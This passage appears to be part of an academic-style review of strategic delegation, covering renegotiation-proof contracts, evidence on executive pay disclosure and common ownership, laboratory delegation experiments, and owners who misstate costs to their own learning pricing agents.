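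The same thing can happen before the rival moves. If firm 1 publishes a sales bonus and can secretly cancel it before production starts, firm 2 is in the same position as if it had never seen the contract. The table shows what the delegating side earns in the two examples, assuming that rewriting a contract is free and that the principal and the delegate have the same information.

| | Quantity game, firm 1 delegates | Ultimatum game, responder delegates |
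|---|---|---|
| No delegate | 1,111 | 1 |
| Visible contract that nobody can change | 1,250 | 4 |
| Secret contract that nobody can change | 1,111 | 1 or 4 |
| Visible contract that the pair can secretly rewrite | 1,111 | 1 |

Making a contract expensive to rewrite can make the commitment more credible. The pair in the ultimatum game can gain only 1 from a new contract, so they will keep the old one if lawyers, delays or board meetings would cost them at least that much. The more a pair could gain by rewriting after the rival has moved, the more expensive rewriting has to be to deter them.

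### When private information keeps a contract in force

Rewriting a contract requires agreement, and people with different information may fail to agree. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a newcomer out of its market. If the firm and its workers have the same information, the contract deters nobody, because they will change it as soon as the newcomer enters. If one side has private information, the firm may be unable to renegotiate a commitment to produce too much, so its threat to do so remains credible. Fulghieri and Nagarajan later reached a similar conclusion about debt.

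In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, Gerratana and Koçkesen analyse an entry game that shows how this works. Suppose an established firm earns 5 if it shares its market with a newcomer. In a price war, it would earn 4 if its costs are low and 1 if they are high. Only the firm will learn its costs, but everyone knows there is a 70 per cent chance that they are low. The newcomer gains 2 if the firm shares the market and loses 1 if the firm fights. Without a contract, the firm would always share, so the newcomer would enter.

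The firm now signs a public contract to pay its bank 3.5 if it ever shares the market. With low costs it would rather fight and keep 4 than share and keep 1.5. With high costs it would still share, because fighting would leave it with only 1. The newcomer therefore faces a 70 per cent chance of a price war if it enters and would lose 0.1 on average, so it stays out.

If the newcomer did enter, a firm with low costs would ask the bank to accept a smaller payment. The firm would gain only 1 by sharing, so it would offer less than 1. A bank that knew the firm's costs would accept, since it would otherwise get nothing. But a firm with high costs would make the same request to avoid paying 3.5. If the bank refuses every request, it has a 30 per cent chance of getting 3.5, or 1.05 on average. That is more than it would get by accepting, so it refuses and the low-cost firm fights.

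A harsher contract would be less credible. If the payment were 5, the firm would fight whatever its costs, and the bank would never receive anything. The bank would then accept half a point from any firm that asked to share, so the threat would no longer be credible. When a contract can be rewritten, a threat remains credible only if the party that has to release the firm might lose by doing so.

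*Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) applies this idea to two-stage games in general. When the contract is visible, the second mover can get the best result available from any plan that would survive renegotiation. When the contract is secret, such a plan can still be part of an equilibrium if it is part of one in the game without contracts.

A commitment can also hold because the third party does not know the rival's move. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, show that the responder in an ultimatum game can make her threat to reject low offers credible by contracting with someone who cannot see the offer. For example, if she buys an insurance policy that pays her 1.10 if the talks fail, she will reject an offer of 1. The insurer would gain by paying her 0.20 to accept it, but she would ask for the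 same 0.20 if she had an offer of 5 that she was going to accept anyway. An insurer who suspects this will refuse, so the proposer has to make a high offer. If she could prove what the proposer had offered, the insurer would pay, and the policy would no longer commit her to rejecting low offers.

Ignorance is not always enough to make a threat credible. In another of their examples, a player threatens to go to her favourite event whatever the other player does. The third party cannot lose by letting her change her mind for an extra fee, so the threat fails for the same reason as the harsh bank contract.

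Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, considered two principals who publicly announce contracts and can then secretly renegotiate them with agents who have private information. An announced contract still matters because the agent can insist on it, so he will accept only a replacement that is at least as good for him. Whether the announcement changes the rival's behaviour depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and whether the rival's action directly helps or harms the principal. In their model, the commitment works only if renegotiation is possible.

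The parties may also be able to create the useful ignorance on purpose. In *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) designed contracts that generate extra private information so that neither side will want to renegotiate. Smart contracts, programs that run on a public blockchain, could carry them out without a trusted intermediary. Their model has one principal, one agent and no rival, so it shows how to keep a contract in force but not whether doing so would influence a rival.

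### Delegates whom money cannot move

Renegotiating a contract usually requires one party to pay the other. Gerratana and Koçkesen report a result by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo that some contracts can commit a player despite renegotiation if the two parties cannot compensate each other. Schelling's sadist might be an example, because an employer who wants him to spare a debtor may have nothing to offer that he would enjoy as much as hurting the debtor.

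But even if changing the contract takes the delegate's consent, the principal can often dismiss or override him alone. Appointing a general who can't be bribed therefore adds no commitment if the government can replace him by telephone once the rival has stood firm. The government needs a reason not to replace him, such as the political penalty that made the central banker's mandate credible in Lohmann's model.

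### A practical test

If a firm tells its competitors that it pays its chief executive to win market share even at a large loss of profit, they should ask about everything that influences her, including private bonuses, her shareholding and her fear of dismissal. If the board publishes a contract that rewards sales but privately promises her a larger reward for profit, the published contract does not commit her to putting sales first. If competitors know only that the firm has hired her, that fact is useful to them only if the firm would have had no reason to hire her except to commit itself to competing aggressively.

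The people who make competitors' decisions must get the information before they decide, and at little cost. Telling a court or a regulator in confidence does not help. It can also be important that someone else doesn't know, as with the bank that didn't know the firm's costs and the insurer that couldn't see the offer. Disclosure rules for executive pay let competitors see part of a contract, but the owner of an AI agent would have to find a way to show them the agent's objective and prevent it from being changed.

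How long the contract must last depends on its purpose. A sales bonus has to stay in force until competitors have committed to their output and the manager has produced hers. If competitors are deciding whether to build a factory that will take three years, a bonus that the board reviews every spring will not deter them. A threat has to stay in force after the rival decides, because the principal is most tempted to withdraw it after the rival has ignored it and before the delegate has carried it out. A rival who is able to wait will also ask when the delegate's mandate ends.

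## Do firms set executive pay to influence their rivals?

American companies must disclose a lot about how they pay their chief executives, so pay is the best place to look for strategic delegation outside the laboratory. The models predict that a large firm whose rivals can see the contract will reward its chief executive for sales or for beating those rivals if it competes on quantity, and will do the opposite if it competes on price.

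This is hard to test because boards have other reasons to write the same contracts. A sales bonus protects an executive from costs she can't control, such as the price of fuel. A bonus for beating rivals protects her from a slump that hits the whole industry. Boards also have to match what other firms would pay for her talent.

In *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry*, Vroom (2006) models firms that choose their structure as well as their managers' bonuses. In a decentralised firm, the production department charges the marketing department more than the goods cost to make, so the marketing manager sells less. The firm may then give that manager an aggressive bonus while its centralised rival chooses a soft one, and both earn more than they would without delegation. Vroom illustrates this with the market for turbine generators, where General Electric was decentralised and watched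 its competitors closely, while Westinghouse kept tight central control. Someone who looked only at the bonuses in a decentralised firm could therefore overestimate how aggressively it competes.

Researchers also have to work out how firms compete. A method Simi Kedia proposed in 2006 estimates whether the extra profit a firm makes from extra sales falls or rises when its rivals sell more. The industry fits the quantity model if that profit falls and the price model if it rises. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, sorted 48 American industries by this method and two others. One is based on how much plant and equipment firms own, and the other on how little they spend on research or advertising to make their products distinctive. The three methods agree on only 21 industries, including coal, which fits the quantity model, and tobacco, which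 fits the price model. They disagree about steel, cars and banking.

### Pay that rises with rivals' profits

In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* (1999), Aggarwal and Samwick found that American executives earned more when rival firms did well, and that the link was stronger in more competitive industries. A board that only wanted to avoid rewarding luck would do the opposite and subtract the rivals' results from the executive's. Aggarwal and Samwick concluded that firms were trying to soften competition, as owners do in the price model. Sung Wook Joh similarly reported in 1999 that executives' pay in Japan rose with the performance of their industry.

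However, pay can rise with rivals' profits even when no board intends to soften competition. When the oil price jumps, every oil company makes more money and can afford to bid for the others' executives, so a board may have to pay its own chief executive more to keep her. A negative link would also be ambiguous, because a board could create one either to filter luck out of pay or to make its manager compete aggressively.

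Kedia found that pay responds more strongly to a firm's own performance in industries that fit the price model. The theory roughly predicts this, because owners who compete on price should put extra weight on profit. But industries such as drugs and coal mining differ in many ways besides how they compete, and Bloomfield points out that neither Kedia nor Aggarwal and Samwick had a rule change that would separate the strategic motive from other influences on pay.

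### Market-share bonuses and hotel ownership

Ritz, who modelled market-share bonuses, also looked for them in company reports from 2004. General Motors tied annual bonuses to market share and net income, and Ford's bonus formula included its worldwide market share. Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed market share among the factors that determined executives' pay. None of the firms he examined paid executives for beating rivals' profits.

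The car makers competed hard. In June 2005 General Motors was giving buyers discounts averaging $7,032 a vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota. But a market-share target also has an ordinary use, since a firm's share doesn't fall just because people are buying fewer cars. General Motors' managers had recommended the "very aggressive" targets, which Ritz interprets as a sign of commitment, though managers may also like targets they can reach by spending the owners' money on discounts. Ritz calls his evidence suggestive but selective. Two of Bloomfield's three methods match the car industry with the price model, in which a bonus for market share would be a mistake.

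In a 2007 study of Texas hotels, Vroom and Javier Gimeno examined ownership. A franchisee keeps the hotel's profit and so has reason to undercut nearby hotels, while a chain can give a salaried manager weaker incentives to do so. The study found price differences consistent with this argument in markets with few competitors. However, a chain may choose to own the hotels in places where prices would have been higher anyway. In a 2012 review of research on strategic delegation, Metin Sengul, Gimeno and Jay Dial likewise treated pay as one of several organisational choices that can commit a firm.

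### A rule that let rivals see the contract

An ideal test would change only whether rivals can see an executive's contract. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2006 came close. Listed companies already had to report how much they paid their top executives, and the rule also made them explain how they set the amount, including which performance measures they used and what the executive would get for meeting a target.

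If Katz was right that secret contracts can't influence rivals, owners had no strategic reason to pay a sales bonus before 2006. The new rule gave them one, but only if their firm was large enough for rivals to care and their industry fitted the quantity model. The SEC wanted to inform investors and had no interest in product markets. The rule also did not change how hard it was to motivate a chief executive.

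Firms could have published their contracts before 2006, but competitors would have had little reason to believe them. Bloomfield cites Morse, Nanda and Seru, who found that firms routinely departed from their announced pay plans between 1993 and 2003. A pay consultant told Bloomfield that this became rarer after 2006 because boards then had to explain any departures.

Bloomfield studied 866 firms between 2002 and 2009 and recorded whether any of the chief executive's pay depended on reaching a sales target. Before the rule, about 15 per cent of firms in industries that fitted the quantity model used such targets, whether the firms were large or small. In 2006 the figure rose to 21 per cent among firms with larger market shares and was 14 per cent among the rest.

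The rule took effect in two steps, which allows a sharper comparison. Companies whose financial year ended in late December had to comply for 2006, and the others for 2007. Among large firms in industries that fitted the quantity model, the use of sales targets rose by about 10 percentage points in 2006 at the companies that had to comply first and did not change at the others. In 2007 it rose by about 12 points at the companies that had to comply second. The table shows, for each way of sorting industries, how much more the use of sales targets rose in 2006 at large firms that had to comply first.

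| Industries sorted by | Fit the quantity model | Fit the price model |
|---|---|---|
| Kedia's method | 13 points | 2 points |
| Plant and equipment | 11 points | 4 points |
| Spending on distinctive products | 10 points | 0 points |

This comparison alone cannot show that the two kinds of industry differed, because the estimates for the price model are too imprecise. A second test, which uses all the firms and their market shares, gives clearer evidence of a difference. After the rule, doubling a firm's market share raised its chance of using a sales target by 2 to 4 percentage points more in industries that fitted the quantity model than in the others.

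Bloomfield then examined firms' production. When a firm adopted a sales target, its production costs rose by about 5 per cent, which suggests that it was producing more. This happened both before and after the rule, and in both kinds of industry, as one would expect if executives respond to their own contracts whether or not outsiders can read them. A firm's production was unrelated to its rivals' sales targets in general, but in industries that fitted the quantity model it was lower when more of its rivals had disclosed such targets under the rule. There, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' disclosed targets was associated with 2.6 per cent lower production costs.

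The published version, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), reports that the change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower margins. This fits the prisoner's dilemma in the quantity model. HKUST (2023) describes a model with a similar dilemma, in which boards must disclose pay and they reward short-term results to commit their managers to aggressive investment. Both firms in the model do worse in the long run.

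### Other explanations for the change

The rule that gave firms a reason to change their contracts also improved the records that researchers use, so some firms may have had sales targets all along and only started to report them in 2006. This is a serious possibility because the SEC adopted the rule in the summer of 2006, after many boards would have set that year's bonuses, although it had proposed the rule in January. Bloomfield left out the 8 per cent of observations in which the firm described its pay too vaguely to classify. More convincingly, he found no similar jump in targets for earnings or cash flow. Better reporting should have revealed more of those targets too, and its effect should not have depended on how the industry competed.

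Boards might also have used sales targets because the ordinary problems of motivating executives had changed. If costs had become harder to predict, for example, boards might have wanted to protect executives from them. They would then probably have changed the share of pay at risk, but that share changed no differently at the large firms in question than at other firms. Gipper found that the new disclosures were associated with higher pay, so the rule did affect contracts in ways unrelated to rivals. But that increase was concentrated at smaller firms, while the move to sales targets was concentrated at larger ones.

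The evidence on rivals' responses is weaker than the evidence on contracts, and Bloomfield presents it as descriptive. The estimate is large enough that it probably includes something besides a response to pay. One standard deviation in rivals' disclosed targets is only about 6 percentage points, so if the relationship were linear, a firm would cut its production costs by about a third when all its rivals went from having no sales targets to having them. In the quantity example, firm 2 cut its output by only a quarter in response to the best possible contract at firm 1.

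Disclosure may also bind boards less than the theory requires. Kim and Shin, in *Enhanced Compensation Disclosure and Ex Post Discretionary Adjustments of Realized Performance*, found that firms often adjust reported earnings per share after the fact when they decide bonuses, and that they have done so more since 2006. A competitor who reads a published bonus target therefore can't be sure which version of the result the board will use. Sales targets may be less open to such adjustments, since sales involve fewer accounting judgements than earnings.

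### What executives do with these incentives

The theory assumes that executive pay affects retail prices, even though chief executives rarely set prices themselves. Bloomfield (2023), in *Performance Pay Plans, Power and Product Prices*, tested this with the prices of about 294,000 products that 116 large American manufacturers sold between 2007 and 2018. A company such as Colgate-Palmolive can dominate the market for toothbrushes and be a minor seller of washing-up liquid. Its chief executive has the same contract in both markets, but the company can gain much from competing aggressively only in the first.

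Firms with half the market charged 5 to 6 per cent less if their chief executive had a sales target, but there was no difference among firms with a twentieth of the market. The difference was larger when pay depended on how the firm's accounting results compared with those of its peers, at about 11 per cent for firms with half the market and 1.5 per cent for those with a twentieth.

Prices fell as soon as firms started paying executives for beating their peers' accounting results, and they fell more in markets where more of those peers competed. Bloomfield found no sudden price change when firms adopted sales targets, and he suggests that executives may first invest in more capacity, which affects prices later. The bonus also might not be the cause of lower prices, since a board that has decided to pursue market share could cut prices and change the bonus as parts of the same plan.

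Either way, these results show how executives behave under such contracts, but boards may not have wanted that behaviour. Bloomfield mentions research finding that firms relied more on pay relative to peers when they belonged to a cartel. Cartel members have agreed to avoid price wars, so a board that used relative pay to make its executives compete aggressively would have less reason to use it there. The finding makes more sense if boards use relative pay to filter out luck and regard the aggression as an unwelcome side effect.

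Executives can also hurt the companies they are compared with in ways that the models leave out and that don't require a rival to back down. Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues (2025), in *Executive Incentives and Strategic Talent Acquisition*, found that firms with relative pay hired significantly more staff away from the peers named in their pay plans than from other rivals in the industry. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures*, found that firms that judge their chief executives by relative share price routinely publish information that lowers their peers' share prices.

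Relative pay has become more common. Bloomfield reports that the share of firms comparing their chief executives' results with those of named peers rose from about 11 per cent in 2006 to 29 per cent in 2019, partly because pay consultants and shareholder advisers recommended it. But Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025), in *Crushing the Competition*, conclude from more than 350,000 executive pay contracts that relative pay has little substance. Only about a tenth of performance goals were relative. Of the firms that used relative pay in 2021, about 40 per cent compared themselves only with a stock-market index such as the S&P 500, which consists mostly of companies they don't compete with.

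Bongioanni and his co-authors put these contracts into a model of competition among American listed firms. Relative pay raised output by 0.09 per cent and lowered markups by 0.06 per cent, compared with what would happen if executives cared only about their own firm's results. If firms with relative goals had based performance pay on those goals alone, the welfare gain would have been about twice as large, but still very small. The model assumes that firms compete on quantity and that managers act on their contracts, so the effects are small because firms put little weight on beating close rivals.

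### Investors who own the rivals too

Large investment funds often own shares in several competing companies. In the price example, most of the gain from a soft manager went to the rival firm. An investor who owns both firms would therefore want soft managers much more than an investor who owns only one.

Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, argue that investors who own shares in competing firms accept weak incentives for chief executives. A chief executive whose wealth depends heavily on the firm's performance works harder to cut costs. Lower costs lead to lower prices, which take customers from the other firms in the investors' portfolio, so common owners have less reason to reward cost-cutting. This can happen even if the chief executive doesn't know who owns the rivals and the middle managers who set prices respond only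 to their own firm's costs.

Antón and his co-authors found that a chief executive's wealth was 10.5 per cent less sensitive to the firm's performance at a firm with a high degree of common ownership (the 75th percentile) than at one with a low degree (the 25th).

To test whether common ownership was the cause, the researchers studied firms already in the S&P 500 when a competitor joined the index. Funds that track the index then had to buy the competitor's shares, so the existing firms' shareholders came to own more of the competitor, while the existing firms kept the same shareholders. Chief executives' incentives at the existing firms weakened gradually afterwards, and had not been weakening before. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but companies usually join the index after a period of success, and a rival's success could affect pay in other ways.

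Critics doubt that investors use pay in this way. Hemphill and Kahan (2019), in *Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, concluded that most of the proposed links between common ownership and weaker competition were implausible or lacked significant evidence, and that institutional investors have only weak incentives to raise the value of their whole portfolio. Walker (2019), in *Common Ownership and Executive Incentives*, considered pay in particular an implausible mechanism. *Does Common Ownership Really Prompt Managers to Compete Less?* (2022), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argued that managers benefit when their own firm does well and that current levels of common ownership don't change this.

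Bloomfield, Friedman and Kim (2024), in *Common Ownership, Executive Compensation, and Product Market Competition*, also found many of the proposed mechanisms implausible, but they developed and tested a model in which common ownership affects competition through executive pay. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they note that executives respond to their own rewards, and that institutions can influence pay by voting on it or through the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. The spread of relative pay seems to conflict with this view, since common owners should dislike contracts that reward an executive for harming their other holdings. But they may not have minded much if most of those contracts have as little effect on competition as Bongioanni and his co-authors found.

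Even if Antón and his co-authors are right, their result is weak evidence for Schelling's idea. A common owner gains directly when one of its firms competes less hard against another, so it would want soft managers even if no rival saw their contracts or reacted to them.

### How much of executive pay the strategic motive could explain

A rough estimate from Bloomfield's figures is that the strategic motive accounts for about a tenth of the sales targets in place after the disclosure rule. This assumes that the rule caused the whole increase of 10 to 13 percentage points among large firms in industries that fit the quantity model. Those firms make up between a quarter and a third of his sample, depending on how he sorts the industries, so the rule would have led 3 or 4 of every 100 firms in the sample to adopt a sales target in order to influence rivals. About 35 of every 100 had a sales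 target after the rule.

The true share could be higher, because Bloomfield could see only whether a firm used a sales target, not how much pay depended on it. A firm that doubled an existing bonus once its rivals could see it would not show up in his results. The share could be lower if some of the increase came from better reporting.

The overall pattern of sales targets suggests that most boards set them for reasons other than influencing rivals. By Kedia's method, about 40 per cent of the observations from industries that fit the price model had a sales target, compared with about 24 per cent of those from industries that fit the quantity model. The other two methods give a gap in the same direction. Sales targets are therefore more common where, according to the theory, they hurt the firm. Many of those boards probably want growth, or want to protect their executives from costs they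 can't control, and are willing to accept whatever their rivals do in response.

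## What people do in laboratory delegation games

A researcher who studies real boards has to guess why they chose a contract, how their firms compete and what their rivals knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter writes the rules of the game, sees every contract exactly and decides who else can see it. She can also change one of these conditions while keeping the others fixed. But the people playing the owners and managers are usually students, and they play for small sums.

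### Owners who avoid the sales bonus

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the quantity model with 72 students in Berlin. Half played owners and half played managers. In each of 15 "years", each owner chose whether to pay her manager for profit alone or to add a sales bonus. Everyone in the market saw both contracts, and the managers then chose among four levels of output.

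Production cost nothing, and the price was 60 minus total output. In theory, two managers without bonuses produce 20 units each, and each owner earns 400. If only one manager has the bonus, he produces 28 units and the other cuts back to 16, so his owner earns 448 and the other owner earns 256. If both have it, they produce 24 each and each owner earns 288. An owner should therefore choose the bonus whatever her rival does.

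Owners chose it only about a fifth of the time. The table gives the figures for three versions of the experiment, along with the managers' average outputs when only one of them had a bonus.

| | Owners choosing the bonus | Output with the bonus | Output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 28 | 16 |
| Same rival throughout, four output decisions a year | 18% | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| New rival each year, four output decisions a year | 16% | 23.9 | 21.5 |
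| New rival each year, one output decision a year | 27% | 26.3 | 20.6 |

Managers without a bonus produced more than they should have, and managers with one did not press their advantage. Huck and colleagues think this is because people dislike earning less than others. A manager who gave way completely, producing 16 units against 28, earned about 33 points while the other manager earned about 68. By producing 20 units instead, he gave up 2 points and reduced the other manager's earnings by about 15. In two of the three versions, 2 points were worth 2.5 pfennigs, or a little over one euro cent.

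This resistance made the bonus a bad choice. When the same two firms met throughout, an owner who alone offered the bonus earned 293 on average, compared with roughly 420 each when neither owner offered it. In the version where managers made one decision a year, the loss was much smaller, about 8 per cent judging by average outputs.

In the first year, 28 of the 36 owners already chose to pay for profit alone, without the bonus. Some may have been trying to cooperate, and others may not have looked far enough ahead to see how a bonus could affect the rival's output. But cooperation usually declines when people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, which would have made the bonus more common over time. Instead, owners in two of the versions chose it less often, and in the second version nobody chose it in the last five years. They had probably learned that the bonus didn't raise their profits.

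So the owners behaved much as the theory predicts, given how the managers played. The theory was wrong about the managers, because it assumes that a rival will back down whenever that is the most profitable response, and these rivals often wouldn't. Still, owners could offer only one size of bonus, and rivals might have resisted a smaller one less.

### When owners can write their own contracts

In *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016) gave owners much more choice. Their 144 participants played 50 rounds. An owner could reward her manager for sales or for beating the rival's profit, and could give that goal almost any weight relative to the firm's own profit.

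These owners rarely paid for profit alone. They chose relative-profit contracts more often than sales contracts, as the theory predicts, and managers produced less when their contracts put more weight on profit. These results support the theory far more than the Berlin result does. However, paying for profit alone was at one end of the scale, and owners tended to choose more balanced weights than the theory recommends. Some may have avoided pure profit because people tend to avoid extremes, not because they wanted a commitment.

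Managers also may not have reacted strongly to their contracts. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), an earlier version of this work, reported that output did not depend on the type of contract or its terms. If a contract doesn't affect the manager's behaviour, the rival firm has no reason to respond to it.

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, put the neutral contract in the middle of the scale. They also tested both halves of the theory, with 180 participants in the Netherlands. Each principal chose a weight λ between 0 and 2, and her agent's pay was

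λ × (his principal's earnings) + (1 − λ) × (the rival principal's earnings).

At λ = 1 the agent wants what his principal wants. A higher λ makes him want the rival to do badly, and a lower one makes him want the rival to do well. The theory predicts an average λ of 1.4 when the agents' choices are strategic substitutes and 0.6 when they are complements.

Principals chose an average λ of 1.38 with substitutes, almost exactly as predicted. With complements they chose 1.19, which made their agents more aggressive when they should have made them softer. They did not move towards 0.6 over the 24 rounds, although by the experiment's formulas two principals would earn 67.2 each if both chose 0.6, compared with 44.4 each if both chose 1. The version published in 2025 reports the same pattern.

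The other result makes the close match with substitutes less impressive. If principals lean towards aggression in both games, much of the 1.38 may have nothing to do with commitment. The difference between the two games is better evidence of strategic thinking, and it was only 0.2, whereas the theory predicts 0.8.

Potters and Yang suggest that, with complements, principals did not need soft contracts because the agents cooperated anyway. That can only be part of the answer, because the agents' choices averaged 7.3, above the 6.6 that their contracts implied but below the 12 that soft contracts should have produced. Potters and Yang also found that a principal's choice of λ influenced the rival's agent less than predicted, which would weaken the case for any distortion, soft or aggressive.

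Principals may do better when they can predict their delegates. Du, Ye and Heywood (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, studied a private firm competing with a public one that aims to maximise welfare. Owners put the predicted weight on sales when a robot played the manager. They did the same with human managers only if they had already practised with the robot. A robot doesn't resent unequal pay, so an owner can concentrate on how the contract changes the game. It seems that people can learn the reasoning behind strategic delegation but don't easily work it out for themselves.

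### Bargaining through delegates

In *Strategic Delegation* (2001), Fershtman and Gneezy let players in an ultimatum game use delegates. A proposer who used one got a larger share, whether he had to use a delegate or chose to. Commitment cannot explain this, because the proposer moves first and his offer is final even without a delegate.

Huck and colleagues mention one possible reason. A responder who rejects a mean offer also hurts the proposer's delegate, but may want to punish only the proposer.

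The responder could use a tough delegate as a commitment, and Potters and Yang note that responders, too, could benefit from a delegate in this experiment. But when the proposer could not observe the delegation, the responder's share fell, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer.

A hidden mandate gave the responder no advantage, which supports the sceptics' main point. But the result goes against Katz's prediction that secret delegation changes nothing. Katz assumed that principals care only about their payoffs, but real responders often reject unfair offers out of anger, and proposers know it. A responder who hands the decision to a hired delegate may give up a threat of rejection that was already credible.

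Koçkesen and Ok argue that a rival who sees a delegate should expect him to be tough, but these proposers expected the opposite. A responder who hires a delegate on secret terms, hoping that his presence will suggest toughness, may get a worse offer than she would have got alone.

Delegates do not always help proposers either. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), principals hired agents from a competitive market to make their offers. Offers were significantly higher when principals had to use agents than when they made the offers themselves. Choy and colleagues conclude that the outcome can depend on the responder's power to reject and on the agent's contract. For instance, an agent who earns nothing if the responder rejects the offer has a reason to offer more of the principal's money.

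When both sides use agents, both may lose. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) found in *Bargaining through agents* that agents wasted substantially more of the possible gains than principals who bargained directly. They argue that this explains why negotiations outside the laboratory often break down, although face-to-face bargaining in the laboratory is extremely efficient. Two delegates both committed to being tough would waste gains in this way, as Segendorff's treaty negotiators did. But so would two agents who misjudged what their principals would accept, so the waste alone doesn't show that anyone was using an agent as a commitment.

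### Delegates who take the blame

A principal may also choose a ruthless delegate so that people will blame the delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, designed an experiment in Zurich that removed the other usual reasons for delegating. A first player divided 20 points among four people. He could give everyone 5, or give 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who had the same interests and no extra information. One of the two remaining players could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others.

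The table shows how many points the first two players lost on average when the outcome was unfair. The last row comes from a version in which the first player could delegate only to a die.

| Who made the unfair choice | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

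When nobody could punish them, 17 per cent of first players delegated, and 56 per cent did when somebody could. Delegating was also their most profitable choice under the threat of punishment. It earned them 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for dividing the points fairly and 4.73 for dividing them unfairly themselves.

Even when groups played the game ten times, the punishers continued to punish mainly the delegate, and first players delegated more often in the second half than in the first. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman in which people could escape some punishment by acting through an intermediary, even when they had left the intermediary with nothing to share.

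Blame-shifting and strategic delegation can look the same to outsiders. Bartling and Fischbacher cite a consultancy that supplies temporary executives to troubled firms and promises in its advertising that the permanent leader who follows will be "untainted" by resentment over unpopular decisions. A union facing such an executive might think the board hired her to make its threat of closures credible, when the board mainly wants someone else to announce them.

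Delegating as a commitment works only if the rival knows about the delegate before acting and believes the delegate will behave differently from the principal. Delegating to shift blame can work afterwards, on workers or voters who had no decision to make, even if the delegate wants exactly what the principal wants. So if nobody knew about a tough delegate until the damage was done, the delegate looks more like a scapegoat than a commitment.

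Blame may also help explain why proposers gained from using delegates in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment. The experiment resembles the bargaining experiments in which ignorance made a proposer's low offer more acceptable without making her more committed to it.

### From students to boards and governments

The small stakes probably make strategic delegation look less effective than it would be between firms. Resisting an aggressive rival cost the Berlin managers about a cent, and an executive might be less willing to do so if it cost her a year's bonus. Wikipedia's article *Ultimatum game* reports 2018 research in which people rejected fewer unfair offers as the amount to divide grew.

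The market experiments also tested only one way of getting a delegate with different goals, which was to change an ordinary person's pay. Those managers still had their own sense of fairness, and some with aggressive contracts held back. Another way is to hire someone who already has the desired goals, as Schelling's extortionist does when he hires a sadist who enjoys the work. A board that finds a chief executive who loves price wars may get a more reliable delegate than any owner in these experiments had, though rivals would still have to recognise her character and back down.

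The students played 15 to 50 rounds and saw the results of each. A board has more time and can pay for advice, but it usually sets pay once a year and never finds out what its rivals would have done under a different contract. If students needed practice with a robot before they chose the predicted contracts, boards may not find those contracts by trial and error.

The laboratory games resemble the decisions of governments less closely than those of boards. The Berlin result does not show whether a government would resist a hawk appointed by a rival out of resentment if doing so might lead to war. A manager in that experiment who produced 20 units instead of 16 against an aggressive rival gave up only about 6 per cent of his pay for that decision.

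## Would firms gain from AI agents more aggressive than themselves?

An owner can make a learning program aggressive by giving it the wrong costs instead of a sales bonus. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied people who each enter some facts about themselves into a program that then plays repeatedly against other people's programs. The programs are no-regret learners, which gradually learn to reply well to what the others do.

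In their example, two firms compete on quantity. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both owners enter the true cost, each program settles on an output of 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each firm earns 1/36.

Now suppose firm 1's owner enters a cost of 3/8. Her program raises its output to 1/4, firm 2's program cuts back to 1/8, and the price falls to 5/8. At its true cost, firm 1 makes only 1/8 per unit, but it sells enough to earn 1/32. If both owners misstate their costs, each enters 2/5. Each firm then produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50.

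This is the quantity model of owners and managers in different units. Entering 3/8 instead of 1/2 has the same effect as giving a manager a profit weight of 0.75. An owner who misstates alone gains 12.5 per cent, and if both misstate, each loses 28 per cent. The percentages are the same in the quantity model, where an owner's profit rose from 1,111 to 1,250 in the first case and fell to 800 in the second.

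Kolumbus and Nisan proved that, with linear demand and costs, neither firm can gain from this contest if both stay in the market. A firm with much lower costs can gain by driving the other out. Suppose the unit costs are 0.30 and 0.55. If both owners enter their true costs, the first firm earns 0.100. If its owner enters 0.10 instead, the second firm stops producing and the first earns 0.1125. Customers pay less than before, because a higher price would bring the second firm back.

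In other games, misreporting can help both users or neither. In one of their examples, the first user gets 2 if both tell the truth. If both misreport a payoff, they get almost 3 and almost 4, which is more than each would get if both were honest. In a variant of matching pennies, either user can gain by misreporting alone, but if both do it, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

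### A mandate that the rival never sees

The sales bonus gave firm 1 no advantage when it was secret, because firm 2 had to guess what firm 1's manager would do. Firm 2's program instead observes firm 1's output in every round and learns that 1/8 is the best reply to 1/4, whatever cost firm 1's owner has entered.

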